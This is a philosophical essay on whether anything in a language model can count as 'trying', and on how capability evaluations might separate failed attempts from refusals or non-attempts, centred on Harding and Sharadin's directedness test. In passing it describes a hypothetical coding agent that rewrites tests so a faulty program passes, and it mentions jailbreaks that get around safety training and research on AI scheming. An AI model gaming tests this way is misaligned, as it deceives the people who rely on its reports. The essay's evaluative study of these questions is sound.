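# What Could Count as Trying in a Prompted Language Model

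## Why claims about what a model can do mention trying

A capability evaluation is a test meant to find out what an AI system can do. For a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, the test usually consists of questions with known answers. An evaluator marks each of the model's answers right or wrong and reports the share it got right. Developers, regulators and researchers then use the score to claim, for example, that the model can pass a bar exam or cannot design a toxic molecule. In doing so, they assume that a wrong answer means the model could not have given the right one.

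Suppose a test asks for the product of 347 and 86, and the model's whole output is "The working is left to the reader." The correct answer is 29,842, so the evaluator scores the output zero. The model may have been unable to do the multiplication. It may have refused because training or an instruction led it to turn down such requests, as a homework tool might so that pupils do their own sums. Or it may have been continuing the prompt as a textbook page, in which case the output is a good continuation, since textbooks often follow an exercise with a sentence like this.

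The score is zero in each case, but the explanations lead to different predictions. If the model cannot multiply, no change of wording will help. If it refused, a different instruction should bring out the answer. If it was continuing a textbook, a few solved examples before the question should do the same. The distinction matters more for dangerous abilities than for multiplication, because an evaluator who mistakes refusal for inability will call a model safer than it is. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) note in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that "jailbreak" prompts, which are worded to get around safety training, draw answers from models that ordinarily refuse the same queries.

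A model can also leave out something it is able to produce when no refusal is involved. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) looked for what it calls non-causal solutions in three models' responses to story and problem-solving tasks. In 90 separate trials, 30 per model, that asked for such solutions outright, the models supplied them 80 to 87% of the time. These trials were exploratory and not preregistered, and the paper warns against using the procedure as a general measure of capability. Even so, the results make it hard to attribute a lack of such solutions in ordinary answers to inability.

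### The conditional analysis

The same problem arises with people. A blank algebra exam is fairly strong evidence that a student cannot do the algebra if she worked at it for two hours, but it is hardly evidence at all if she slept through it, because she never tried.

Philosophers have built this thought into a definition of ability called the conditional analysis, which says that a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), since revised, calls it the most prominent theory of its kind and adds that even those who reject it must explain why it comes so close to the truth. On this analysis, only the working student's paper tests the conditional, because the sleeping student did not try.

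G. E. Moore suggested early in the twentieth century that "I could have walked a mile in twenty minutes this morning" may mean only that I would have done so if I had chosen to. J. L. Austin replied in *Ifs and Cans* (1956), the classic criticism of this view, that a golfer who tries to hole a very short putt and misses may still rightly insist that he could have holed it.

Austin's golfer is a problem for anyone who infers inability from a single failed attempt. One reply, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes a specific ability (being in a position to hole this putt now) from a general one (being able to hole putts like it). On this reply, the conditional analysis covers only the specific ability, which the golfer lacked at that moment. Capability evaluations mostly concern general abilities, and the natural way to test those is through repeated attempts. Harding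 and Sharadin therefore ask for reliable success over many questions, so that a single unlucky miss or lucky hit doesn't decide the result.

Repetition does not help with a case that Keith Lehrer described in 1968. A man has a pathological aversion to red sugar candy, perhaps because it reminds him of drops of blood. He would take a piece if he chose to, so the conditional holds, but he is unable to take one because he cannot choose to. A model that refuses a task under every prompt anyone has found may be in a similar position. It might succeed if it tried, but no known prompt makes it try. Whether to call that an ability seems to depend on who is asking. Someone worried that the model will be stolen and its safety training removed will want to say yes, while a customer who needs the task done today has little reason to.

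Trying matters for successes too. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The output, 57, is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add, because the model was following an instruction to repeat a number that happened to be the sum.

Their own proposal applies the conditional analysis to machines. Roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs. They class language models as non-agents for convenience, and they do not claim that anything in a model counts as trying in the full human sense. But the conditional has no content unless something stands in for trying.

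A user's effort is not enough to show what a language model can do. Moore gave the example of a ship that could have gone faster, which he took to mean that she would have gone faster if her officers had chosen. Austin pointed out that someone other than the ship does the choosing here, as must be the case, since a ship is inanimate. Similarly, a model might be said to be able to do whatever it would do if its user tried to get it done. This works for engines, which respond to the throttle. But a user can try her hardest to get a product out of a language model and still receive the sentence about the reader, which inability, refusal or textbook continuation could each explain. To choose among these explanations, she needs an analogue of trying, meaning whatever in or about the model could play the part that trying plays in claims about what people can do.

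### How a prompted model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text as a list of tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words, and computes one score for every token in its vocabulary.

A short procedure outside the network turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of token i is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the highest-scoring token rises to about 87%. The procedure then selects one token, either by taking the most probable or by drawing at random according to the probabilities,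 a step called sampling. The selected token goes on the end of the list, and the computation runs again on the longer list to produce the next one.

The weights come from training, which begins with next-token prediction. An algorithm runs the network over text from websites, books and computer code, often trillions of words, and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Given "To be or not to", a trained network should put most of the probability on "be". *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) calls the resulting base model a "highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". A base model continues documents, so if it is given a single multiplication question, it may produce the answer, but it may equally produce nine more questions, because worksheets list questions that way.

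Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers train it further on examples of requests paired with suitable responses, then adjust it using people's rankings of its responses to favour helpful, honest and harmless output. Models refuse harmful requests largely because of this stage.

The prompt is the text already on the list when the model begins its output. It contains the user's question and often much that the user never sees, such as the company's standing instructions or descriptions of tools the model can call. Many current models also produce reasoning tokens, text that works on the problem before the final answer. The model generates these in the same loop as all other tokens, and they stay on the list, so the final answer depends on them as well as on the question. Developers often provide an effort setting, which controls how much computation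 the model spends on a request.

Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the network's function alone. They count the prompt, the sampling procedure and even the division of text into tokens as background conditions, which are everything an evaluator holds fixed when asking a test question. For a person judging whether vases are forgeries, these conditions would include the light in the room and the time allowed for each vase. They admit that the line between model and conditions is largely conventional, but where it is drawn affects the search for trying. If adding "show your answer" to the prompt turns a textbook continuation into an attempt, then part of what makes it an attempt lies outside the model as they define it.

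This description includes scores, probabilities, a selection and a growing list, but nothing labelled "trying". The loop runs the same way whether the output is the right product, a wrong one, a refusal or the sentence about the reader, so no step occurs only when the model is attempting the multiplication. Saying that a language model always tries to predict the next token would not separate failed attempts from outputs that were never attempts, because it would be true of every output.

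A model's training objective also does not show that the model has nothing corresponding to trying. Millière and Buckner call one version of this inference the "redescription fallacy". It claims that a model cannot reason because the first stage of training minimises errors in predicting tokens, so predicting tokens is all the model does. The inference ignores post-training, which optimises the model for other things, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. A description of a person's firing neurons would not mention trying either, although people do try. Whether a model has a state or a pattern of behaviour that can fill the role of trying is a question to investigate in trained models.

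### Five candidates

Five things have some claim to be the analogue of trying.

- Directedness belongs to an output when its being aimed at the given task explains it best, whether or not it succeeds; this is what Harding and Sharadin put in the place of trying. The evidence comes from conceptual analysis and from experiments that alter a question (changing 347 to 348, for instance) to find out whether the output changes as that aim would predict.
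- Acceptance of the instruction would make trying a matter of taking up the request, as opposed to a refusal, which declines because the model should not or will not do the task, or an abstention, which declines because the model does not know or is unsure. Tests that count attempts separately from correct answers bear on it, and so do experiments with base models, which may continue the document instead of taking up any request.
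- Reasoning effort treats trying as a quantity: the more computation a model spends on a problem, for example in reasoning tokens, the harder it tries. Experimenters can vary this directly, through effort settings and limits on tokens, and measure what happens to the rate of success.
- A task representation is an internal state of the model that carries which task is to be done and affects what it outputs. The evidence comes from interpretability research, which reads and alters the states inside a network.
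- A persona is a character whose traits and aims the output expresses, such as the Assistant, the one that post-training gives to a commercial chat model, and on this proposal the character does the trying. Experiments that change the persona while keeping the task fixed bear on it, along with arguments about whether a character of this kind can try at all.

The same behavior can count as trying under some of these candidates and not under others. For example, a coding agent, a model that works through long tasks with software tools, might be told to repair a faulty program. It agrees, produces thousands of reasoning tokens, and rewrites the tests so that the faulty program passes them. By acceptance and effort, it tried to repair the program, but by directedness it probably did not, because the aim of passing the tests explains its output better. Observations of working agents are therefore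 relevant to several candidates at once, as are experiments on goal-directedness, the extent to which a model uses its abilities toward the goal it was given.

Being able to read a piece of information from a model's internal states shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner describe stronger evidence from work that erased information about singular and plural from a model's states, after which the model did worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. A task representation needs this kind of causal evidence before it can stand in for trying.

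*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers, questions whether "pretending" is the right word for the behaviour of a system that has no unique identity. "Trying" seems open to the same doubt. The same weights can produce the lines of a patient tutor, a textbook author or a bored pupil, and if the model gets a multiplication wrong, it is not obvious which of these personas, if any, the error should count against.

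The question is then whether any of the five is defined well enough for evaluators to tell whether a given output was an attempt, and to have good reason to agree. If one of them is, evaluators can set aside the failures that were not attempts and judge ability by the rest. If none is, "it would succeed if it tried" has no settled meaning for a language model, and claims about what models can do need another basis. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) offers one. It justifies talk of capabilities by how useful such talk is for describing, predicting and evaluating what models do, without requiring each capability to correspond to a real structure inside the model. An evaluator who accepts this still has to decide whether to score "The working is left to the reader" as a failed multiplication.

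## What philosophers say trying is, and five tests for an analogue

We can usually tell whether a person who failed at something was trying to do it. If one pupil crosses out three wrong products and hands in a fourth, while another only draws horses in the margin, we know that only the first was trying to multiply. Philosophers of action agree about most cases like these, but they disagree about what the first pupil had or did that the second didn't. Each answer suggests a different thing to look for in a language model.

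They also disagree about how often people try. Wittgenstein wrote that when he raises his arm he does not usually try to raise it. On his view, as the Brains Blog's *Are you trying?* (2016) illustrates it, people try when someone is holding the arm down or when it has gone numb, but not when they reach for the shampoo or hail a taxi. The opposing view, the Ubiquity Thesis, is that every intentional action involves trying. Ludwig's *Let me go and try* reports an argument for it by Brian O'Shaughnessy. An onlooker who wrongly suspects that something will stop a man from raising his arm can faultlessly remark that he will at least try. Such an onlooker could be present at any action, so it is always appropriate to say that the person acting tries. We seldom mention it because "he tried" conveys less than "he did it" and so hints at trouble.

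Ludwig is not fully persuaded. Suppose he stays in bed an extra half hour on a Saturday. A friend who believes he has a compulsion to get up and work says that he is trying to stay in bed. It sounds very strange to Ludwig to add that she knows he is trying. He allows that "try" may have a strict use, which implies doubt or difficulty, and a looser one that does not. He thinks nothing about human agency depends on which is correct.

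Claims about ability need the looser use. Holguín and Lederman (2024) point out in *Trying without fail* that someone who knows she can raise her arm without effort often also knows that she would raise it if she tried. If trying required a struggle, the conditional analysis would not cover the things people do most easily.

### What happens when someone tries

When a woman raises her arm, her arm rises, but it could also rise because somebody lifted it. *Arm Raising and Arm Rising* (Hornsby 1980) begins with the question of what else has to be true for her to have raised it. One answer is that she tried. In *Actions*, Hornsby argued that all actions are tryings and that they occur inside the body. O'Shaughnessy identified trying with willing and treated it as a component of actions such as raising an arm. D. M. Armstrong held that an intentional action is an event that a trying causes in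 the right way. In all three accounts, trying is a mental event that can occur even when the body does not respond.

The case of Landry's patient, which William James described in the nineteenth century, seems to have persuaded both O'Shaughnessy and Hornsby. The man could not sense the position or movement of his arm. His doctor blindfolded him, asked him to raise the arm at a signal, and held it down. When the blindfold came off, the patient was surprised to find that he had not raised his arm.

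*The Metaphysics of Action*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by David-Hillel Ruben, sets out O'Shaughnessy's argument from this case. The patient must have tried, because his trying explains why he believed that his arm was up. Something at that moment made it true that he tried. His decision to act at the signal caused it, and its effects included the messages that travelled down his nerves. Something with a time, causes and effects is an event, so his trying was an event. A person with a paralysed arm might try to raise it without contracting any muscles, which philosophers call naked trying. If the Ubiquity Thesis is true, an event of this kind may also be present in successful actions.

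Steward (2001), in *Do Actions Occur Inside the Body?*, accepts that all actions are tryings but denies that they occur inside the body. She argues that we seem able to see people raise their arms, and that we could not see this if the raising were hidden inside them. Ludwig rejects inner acts of will altogether. He finds no intention in himself to perform one, and he sees no reason why moving an arm should need an act of will to start it if an act of will can happen without an earlier one.

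On Ludwig's own account, "she tried to open the door" is short for "she did something with the intention of opening the door". "Did something" stands in for a more specific description, such as "turned the knob", "pushed" or "kicked". These actions need to share only their aim, so there is no such thing as a trying. Part of his evidence is grammatical. English allows "his violent opening of the door" and "his openings of the door", but not "his violent trying to open the door" or "his tryings to open the door". If "trying" stood for a type of event, it should accept adjectives and plurals as "opening" does. But the noun "attempt" accepts both, which weakens this evidence.

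Naked trying is awkward for Ludwig, since the paralysed person seems to have done nothing. He replies that "doing" covers more than acting. "Snoring" can answer "What was he doing?", even though snoring is not an action. In this wide sense, the paralysed person did start carrying out an intention to raise the arm. This brings Ludwig close to the mental-event view in cases of paralysis, although he can still say that in ordinary cases the doing is something like turning a knob.

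Jonathan Payton holds the opposite view of the grammar, that sentences about trying report particular events, namely attempts. *Reply to 'attempts'* (Ruben 2022) sets out two of Payton's arguments. In the first, Charlie saw Alice try to kiss Beth, and David saw it too. "It" seems to refer to something both men saw, and this cannot be Alice herself, because Charlie could have seen her feet from under a table and missed the attempt. The second concerns adverbs. "Alice tried to open the door noisily" can mean that her attempt made a noise, even if the door never opened, so there must have been an attempt that made the noise.

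Ruben, who denies that there are any attempts, answers that the men saw an action that Alice believed to be a means of kissing Beth, such as leaning forward, and that the noise came from an action such as turning a key. He replaces attempts with a conditional: Alice tried to open the door if, in the right conditions, she would have opened it intentionally. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this reverses the order of explanation. If Landry's patient would have raised his arm had it been free, that must be because everything that depended on him had already happened, and we might as well call that event a trying.

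The objection is about the order of explanation, so Ruben's conditional may still be a useful sign of trying. On Ludwig's summary, the right conditions include an appropriate level of skill. A student who would have solved the equation had she known enough algebra was trying to solve it, whereas a sleeping student would have written nothing however much algebra she knew.

### Trying without belief, desire or intention

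Holguín and Lederman do not choose among these accounts, and they suspect that neither trying nor action can be analyzed in terms of the other. They ask instead what follows from the fact that someone tried, and argue that much less follows than many philosophers have supposed.

People who buy lottery tickets are trying to win, so trying does not require believing that success is likely. Philosophers disagree more about whether someone can try to do what she is certain she cannot do. Holguín and Lederman imagine a demonstration for the shareholders of a company that builds walls, in which someone pushes a wall as hard as he can to prove that it will not fall. If he only pretended to try, the demonstration would be a fraud. If the wall did fall, it would be odd for him to insist that he had only been pretending to try. Similarly, a teacher who knows that nobody can trisect a 60-degree angle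 with straightedge and compass can try to do so in front of a class. Hornsby had already allowed for such cases, on the ground that a person may have a motive for trying beyond any motive for succeeding.

Holguín and Lederman argue that trying does not require wanting to succeed either. In their example, a woman plays chess against a much stronger but fragile friend, who has a 99% chance of winning. He would be devastated if he lost or if he noticed that she wasn't trying her hardest, and he is good at noticing. If she doesn't care about the result for its own sake, her best course is to try as hard as she can to beat him, even though she doesn't want to win.

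Holguín and Lederman conclude that neither the chess player nor the man at the wall intends to succeed. Ludwig disagrees, because his paraphrase of "tried" contains an intention. He accepts that people can try what they believe impossible, but holds that they then also intend it. If only a real attempt will show that a boulder is too heavy to lift, and a real attempt requires the intention to lift it, then there is a reason to form that intention. We hesitate to call it an intention because "I intend to lift it" suggests that the speaker has some chance. Holguín and Lederman's description seems closer to ordinary speech, but Ludwig's explains what makes the push an attempt to topple the wall in particular. On both descriptions, the man directs his push at toppling the wall.

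The person in each of these cases lacks one particular attitude towards success but has plenty of beliefs, desires and intentions, so the cases do not show that something with no beliefs or desires could try. Holguín and Lederman regard trying without that attitude as a mark of cognitive sophistication, and they suggest that in much of the animal kingdom trying may be a reliable sign of belief, desire and intention. An analogue of trying in a language model therefore need not include a desire to get the answer right, but whether it could exist in a system without any desires is a further question.

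Holguín and Lederman mainly argue that trying to do something and trying to try to do it are the same thing. Someone asked to lift a rock with her mind might stare at it, scrunch up her face and imagine it rising. She has then tried to lift the rock, even though she won't succeed. Holguín and Lederman can't find a sensible description of someone who tries to try this but fails to try. It would be odd to say, for example, that she failed to try because she scrunched her face the wrong way. Conversely, someone advised to "try to try" something impossible can follow the advice simply by trying.

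The thesis depends on their argument about belief. Suppose people could try to do only what they thought possible. Someone certain that nobody can square the circle would then be unable to try to square it. But if that person mistakenly thought that people can try to do impossible things, they could still try to try.

In a harder objection, a yoga instructor tells a student not to try to breathe from the diaphragm but to let it happen. The student breathes from it in a conscious, forced way, so he seems to have tried without trying to try. Holguín and Lederman reply that he was not consciously trying to try but may still have been doing so, just as musicians try to play in tune without thinking about it. Ludwig also finds nothing extra in trying to try, because the first steps towards trying to open a door are just the first steps towards opening it. O'Shaughnessy thought talk of trying to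 try unintelligible, and in *The Will* he placed trying itself beyond the scope of the will.

A student who hands in a blank exam paper therefore cannot be excused on the grounds that she tried to try but failed. It does not follow that people can always try. Holguín and Lederman mention a person with a chip in her brain that would kill her as soon as it detected the start of an attempt. They also mention proving that a particular number is prime when it has more digits than the universe has atoms. Nobody could get such a number in mind well enough to attempt the proof. Lehrer's man who cannot choose red candy is a milder case.

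### Trying and trying hard

Holguín and Lederman study a permissive sense of "trying", in which a person who does something with no effort can still have tried to do it. "I can beat him without even trying" uses a more demanding sense, which they take to mean trying hard or with sufficient effort.

Researchers disagree about what effort is. Massin (2024), in *The nature and difficulty of physical efforts*, discusses the view that to make an effort is to apply force to an object in order to move it or hold it still. On this view, an effort has an aim, can succeed or fail, and may or may not meet resistance. By contrast, *An integrated perspective of effort and perception of effort* defines effort as the energy someone uses to perform a physical or mental action. This definition includes involuntary activities and energy use that doesn't help to achieve a goal.

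If effort is energy, it can occur without trying, as when a person shivers. Trying can also occur without physical effort, as when a paralysed person tries to raise an arm and exerts no force. The amount of effort also doesn't show what someone is trying to do. A student who works for two hours on the wrong problem sheet has worked hard but has not attempted the right one. How hard an effort feels is a separate matter because, as Massin observes, an effort's difficulty does not always depend on the force exerted. Effort is still good evidence of trying, since people seldom exhaust themselves over something they are not trying to do.

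### Five tests

An analogue can replace trying in "the model would succeed if it tried" only if it plays the role that trying plays in claims about people. Each of the five tests covers one part of that role.

*Independence* means that an evaluator can settle whether there was an attempt without knowing whether it succeeded. An archer who shoots into fog has tried to hit the target, and her coach knows this before anyone checks whether she hit it. Without independence, an evaluator could excuse every failure as a non-attempt, and no failure would count against an ability. All the accounts support the test. If trying is a mental event, it can occur without the movement it aims at. On Payton's account, an attempt to open a door can make a noise even if the door stays shut. Ludwig notes that "I tried to open the door" entails neither that it opened nor that it did not. Human trying passes the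 test with a few exceptions. For instance, Holguín and Lederman remark that trying to think about Confucius may already require thinking about him.

One of Ludwig's cases casts some doubt on the claim that trying is independent of competence. A man saw someone flap his arms in front of a door just as it happened to open, and now he flaps his own arms in front of it. He sincerely believes he is trying to open the door, but an onlooker may doubt that flapping has enough to do with opening doors to count as trying. Ludwig leaves the question open. If only suitable means count, then trying requires a little competence, and an evaluator who applied that rule would not count the most incompetent attempts.

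*Specificity* means that the attempt is at one task and not another. A boy who writes "nite" in a spelling test may be trying to spell "night" or trying to make his friends laugh, and only the first bears on whether he can spell. Ludwig's account supports this test most directly because it identifies an attempt by the intention behind it. A mental event or a Paytonian attempt passes only if something about it determines its aim, and a quantity of energy has no aim. Harding and Sharadin's notion of directedness is less demanding, since it requires no intention and the aim is found in the best explanation of an output.

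The specific aim of a person's trying is not always clear. Michael Bratman described a player who guides a missile towards a target in each of two video games, one with each hand. The games are linked so that she cannot hit both targets, and a hit in one shuts down the other. Bratman says that she is trying to hit each target, since each separately guides one of her hands. Ludwig says that she is trying to hit one or the other. He points out that a player who was trying to hit both together, and who would lose if she hit only one, would also guide her missiles separately. The same movements can therefore serve different aims, and the philosophers disagree even though the example stipulates what the player knows and wants.

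*Absence* requires that some failures not count as attempts. The student who slept through the algebra exam neither solved the equations nor tried to. This test rules out any analogue that is present in every output, such as a supposed aim of predicting the next token. It is consistent with the Ubiquity Thesis, which says only that people who act intentionally are trying to do something. The pupil who drew horses was trying to draw horses, though not to solve the equations. An evaluator therefore has to judge absence task by task, which she can do only if she can already tell what an attempt is aimed at.

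The boundary also depends on the purpose of the question. Holguín and Lederman describe someone who trained for Everest and bought a ticket to Nepal before a pandemic cancelled the trip. If a stranger asks whether she has ever tried to climb Everest, "yes" would mislead. But she can truthfully say yes to a friend she had promised to try, who asks whether she even tried. Ludwig would count buying the ticket as preparation, like buying a can of paint for a house one means to paint later. Human trying passes the test of absence once someone has decided how far a person must get for it to count as trying. Anyone who reports how often a group of people attempted something has made that decision, even if she doesn't state it.

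*Subject* requires that whatever tries is also what has the ability. A coach may try for years to get a runner under four minutes for the mile, but her trying shows nothing about how fast she herself can run. In Ludwig's paraphrase, the person who did something is also the person who intended the result. Hornsby resisted the idea, which the mental-event view can suggest, that the patient's brain did the trying. Steward recounts Hornsby's example of Peter switching on a kettle, in which neurons fire, muscles contract, a finger moves and the element heats up. Nothing in that sequence marks where Peter's action begins and ends, and Hornsby concluded that only someone thinking about Peter as a person could pick the action out. Human trying passes this test easily, since the person who tries is normally also the one who succeeds. Holguín and Lederman hold that even someone who tries a thing only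 because others have brainwashed her is the one who tries.

*Detectability* means that an evaluator can tell whether there was an attempt. Payton's and Steward's accounts support this best, since on both an observer can often see someone try directly. If trying is an inner event, the observer has to infer it. Ruben agrees that nobody can see a naked trying, but notes that an observer might infer one from a wrinkled face and the knowledge that the person has been told to try. Landry's doctor saw that the patient's arm did not move, and the patient's surprise showed that there had been an attempt.

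People usually pass this test, except when they have a reason to conceal what they are doing, such as a claimant who exaggerates a weak grip for an insurance examiner. The examiner can still repeat the grip test, look for signs of strain and compare the result with what the claimant lifts at home. An analogue of trying in a language model could do as well as people do without being visible in every output, but evaluators would need a comparable way to check doubtful cases.

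## Trying as the best explanation of an output

An examiner who suspects a claimant of faking a weak grip can change the test and see whether the grip changes as it would if the weakness were real. Harding and Sharadin propose checking a language model's output in much the same way. They start from a simpler account of capability, on which a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds at it under some set of background conditions. They think most machine learning researchers hold this account without stating it.

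The word "reliably" excludes flukes. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token uniformly at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any answer that a real model produces, so it could pass the bar exam by luck, but it can't do law. The words "some set of background conditions" allow for bad testing, because a model that succeeds with one prompt does not lose an ability by failing with another.

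The simpler account goes wrong when a model succeeds reliably by doing something other than the task. A dealer might separate Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has memorised the collection, or because the forgeries in it happen to be the most worn. Harding and Sharadin give the example of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT scored well on questions about whether a conclusion follows from some premises, but it relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote questions on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, its scores fell. Memorised test questions can mislead evaluators in the same way with the much larger models that have replaced BERT, and outsiders seldom know what text a commercial model was trained on.

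### The definition and the behavioural test

To exclude such successes, Harding and Sharadin add a condition about what the output is aimed at. A model can do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, then the model succeeds at the task. This replaces trying with directedness in the conditional analysis. The "task" includes a choice of how to test it, such as which pairs of numbers to ask about.

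We often give explanations of this kind, as when we say that a man rummaging in a drawer is looking for the corkscrew. Philosophers disagree about whether such an explanation is a causal one, for instance about his beliefs and desires. Harding and Sharadin leave this open, because we can judge the explanation by its predictions. If it is right, he will push a spoon aside and stop when he gets to the corkscrew.

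An evaluator can test the predictions for a language model by changing its input. Under Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test, an output is directed at a task if it changes when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and stays the same when the input changes in other ways.

Suppose a model outputs 57 when the prompt is "What is 23 + 34?" If the model is trying to add, its output should change when 23 is replaced with 24, because the sum changes, but should still be 57 when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The output doesn't have to be correct to meet these conditions, so a model that output 56 for both wordings, and 57 when 23 was replaced with 24, would count as trying to add and failing.

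If the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", the output is 57, but it will probably stay at 57 when 23 becomes 24. If so, the output is not directed at adding and is better explained as directed at repeating the number in the instruction. To test this explanation, the evaluator can change "output 57" to "output 61", which should change the output, and change the word "output" to "say", which should not.

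In another case, the prompt contains an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60, followed by the same sum, and the model happens to output 57. Replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" would not change a sum, but it will probably change a random number. If the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60 are equally likely, the chance of getting 57 again is about 9% with one rewording, and less than one in a thousand with three rewordings that must all give 57. One rewording is therefore a fairly weak test. Sampling can also change a model's output when the input stays the same. An evaluator can control for this by always taking the most probable token, or by running each version many times and comparing how often each answer appears.

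The two conditions are not quite enough, because a model that multiplies whenever it is asked to add would meet both conditions for adding. It outputs 782 for 23 + 34, 816 when 23 becomes 24, and 782 again when only the wording changes. To find out which task the model is doing, the evaluator needs a change that affects the answer to one task and not the other. For example, 24 + 33 has the same sum as 23 + 34, but the product changes from 782 to 792. Harding and Sharadin say that evaluators must look for changes like this, and that addition has to explain the output better than multiplication does. The test can still go wrong if the evaluator doesn't think of the other things the model might be doing.

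### The evaluation protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure for evaluators:

1. Decide how to test the task, and write many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts, and run the questions under each.
3. Check each output for directedness, using a test fixed in advance.
4. Discard the outputs that are not directed at the task.
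5. Conclude that the model has the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions that remain. Otherwise conclude that it lacks the ability.

An evaluator has to choose the test of directedness before seeing the results, because otherwise she could excuse any failure.

In an invented example, a model answers 100 multiplication questions under one prompt. Seventy of its outputs pass the test of directedness, and 63 of those are right. Of the other 30, 2 are right by luck and 28 are wrong. The raw success rate is 65%, but the success rate given directedness is 63 out of 70, or 90%, because it excludes all 30 outputs that failed the test, including the lucky ones.

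Harding and Sharadin warn that the result is less trustworthy when the evaluator has discarded more outputs. If only 10 outputs had passed and 9 were right, success given directedness would still be 90%, but a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 98%, compared with about 81% to 95% for 63 out of 70. The remaining questions may also be unusually easy. This bias affects any test in which the model's outputs determine which questions count as attempted.

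The protocol lets evaluators use different prompts for different models. HELM, a collection of benchmarks from 2022, deliberately gave every model the same prompts. Harding and Sharadin think using the same prompts can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. They would instead compare each model at its best. The evaluator would discard any answer that a model copied from its prompt, because a model that copies the answer is not directed at the multiplication. A prompt that contains the answer therefore would not raise a model's score that way.

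### What changes when prompts and training change

Harding and Sharadin also use the distinction between attempts and success to describe common prompting techniques. A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question. They think it works partly by getting the model to try the task instead of something else. A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to write out its steps. They think this affects only how likely the model is to succeed when it tries, not whether it tries. In the invented example, solved examples should raise the number of directed outputs above 70, and written steps should raise the success rate above 90%.

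Harding and Sharadin interpret post-training in a similar way. Adjusting a model to suit people's preferences changes its weights relatively little, and others can easily undo the effect with a little further training or get around it with a jailbreak. The model produces hate speech much less often than before, but Harding and Sharadin conclude that it still can and that it now tries to less often.

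This was a reasonable description of post-training when they wrote. Developers have since added long periods of training that reward the model for solving problems in mathematics and programming, in order to make it better at those tasks. So we can't assume that post-training affects only the attempts. Harding and Sharadin also see a difficulty with a model trained so thoroughly that it never tries a task. Such a model would be in the position of Lehrer's man with the red candy.

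A model can have an ability in general but lack it in use. Suppose a company adds a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output before the user sees it. On this account, the model still has the ability to produce harmful outputs, but the model and filter together do not. Conversely, a model that has memorised the answers to every question its users will ever ask can answer those questions, even if it has no general ability to answer new ones.

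### What outputs leave unsettled

Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour never fully settles which explanation is best. If two tasks call for the same outputs under all conditions, no change to the input can distinguish them. Their example is understanding a text and being sensitive to which words tend to occur together. Evaluators can assume a good deal about how other people think, but they know much less about how a language model works.

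Some tasks also have no irrelevant details for the evaluator to change. In translation, for example, almost any change to the sentence matters to the task. Even when a question has irrelevant details, it can be hard to say how much to alter it before a memorised answer stops being useful.

In such cases, Harding and Sharadin think that researchers may have to look inside the model and alter its internal states. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an account of capability that goes further, on which a model can add if it contains any circuit (a part of the network that carries out a particular computation) that can perform addition, even if the circuit is inactive when someone asks for a sum. A model told to output 57 would then still have the ability, and nobody would need to decide whether it had tried. But it is much easier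 to imagine finding a circuit for addition than one for writing a legal brief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that current methods for looking inside models are too fragile to use alone and need support from behaviour. If so, internal evidence can help researchers choose between explanations of an output, but it can't replace studying behaviour.

### Errors without a pattern

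The behavioural test can fail models that are trying but are bad at the task. A pupil who muddles her carrying might get a different wrong product each time she multiplies 347 by 86, but she is plainly trying to multiply. If a model does the same, its answer changes when the evaluator only rewords the question. The answer then fails the test, and the evaluator discards the errors that best show the model's weakness.

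To see how large the effect could be, suppose a model gets any multiplication right with probability 0.7 on each run, however the question is worded, and never gives the same wrong answer twice. An evaluator asks 100 questions, asks each again in different words, and keeps only the answers that stay the same. The model answers about 49 questions correctly both times (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so she keeps about 49 answers, all correct. She then reports a success rate of 100% for a model that is wrong 30% of the time. She also discards about 21 answers that were right the first time because the model got the reworded question wrong.

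Success given directedness would be 100% even if the model were right only one time in five, though only about 4 outputs in 100 would then remain. Harding and Sharadin's warning about discarding too much applies when 4 outputs remain, but it is less clear that it applies when 49 do. The problem also affects what they say about chain of thought. If writing out the steps raised the probability of a right answer from 0.7 to 0.9, the share of outputs that stayed the same would rise from 49% to 81%. The test would then count the model as trying more often, when by their account it is only succeeding more often.

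Real errors are rarely this scattered, and a test that requires the same output twice will count many of them if the model repeats its mistakes. Any such test still favors right answers, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones.

Harding and Sharadin offer the behavioural test as only one way of finding the best explanation, so they can reasonably reply that the best explanation of a bad answer may still be that it was an attempt. Asked for 347 × 86, a model that multiplies badly might output five-digit numbers near 30,000. When 86 becomes 43, its outputs might fall to around 15,000. These outputs are wrong and they vary, but an aim of multiplying predicts them much better than an aim of giving random numbers. An evaluator who required outputs to stay close rather than identical would still count these failures.

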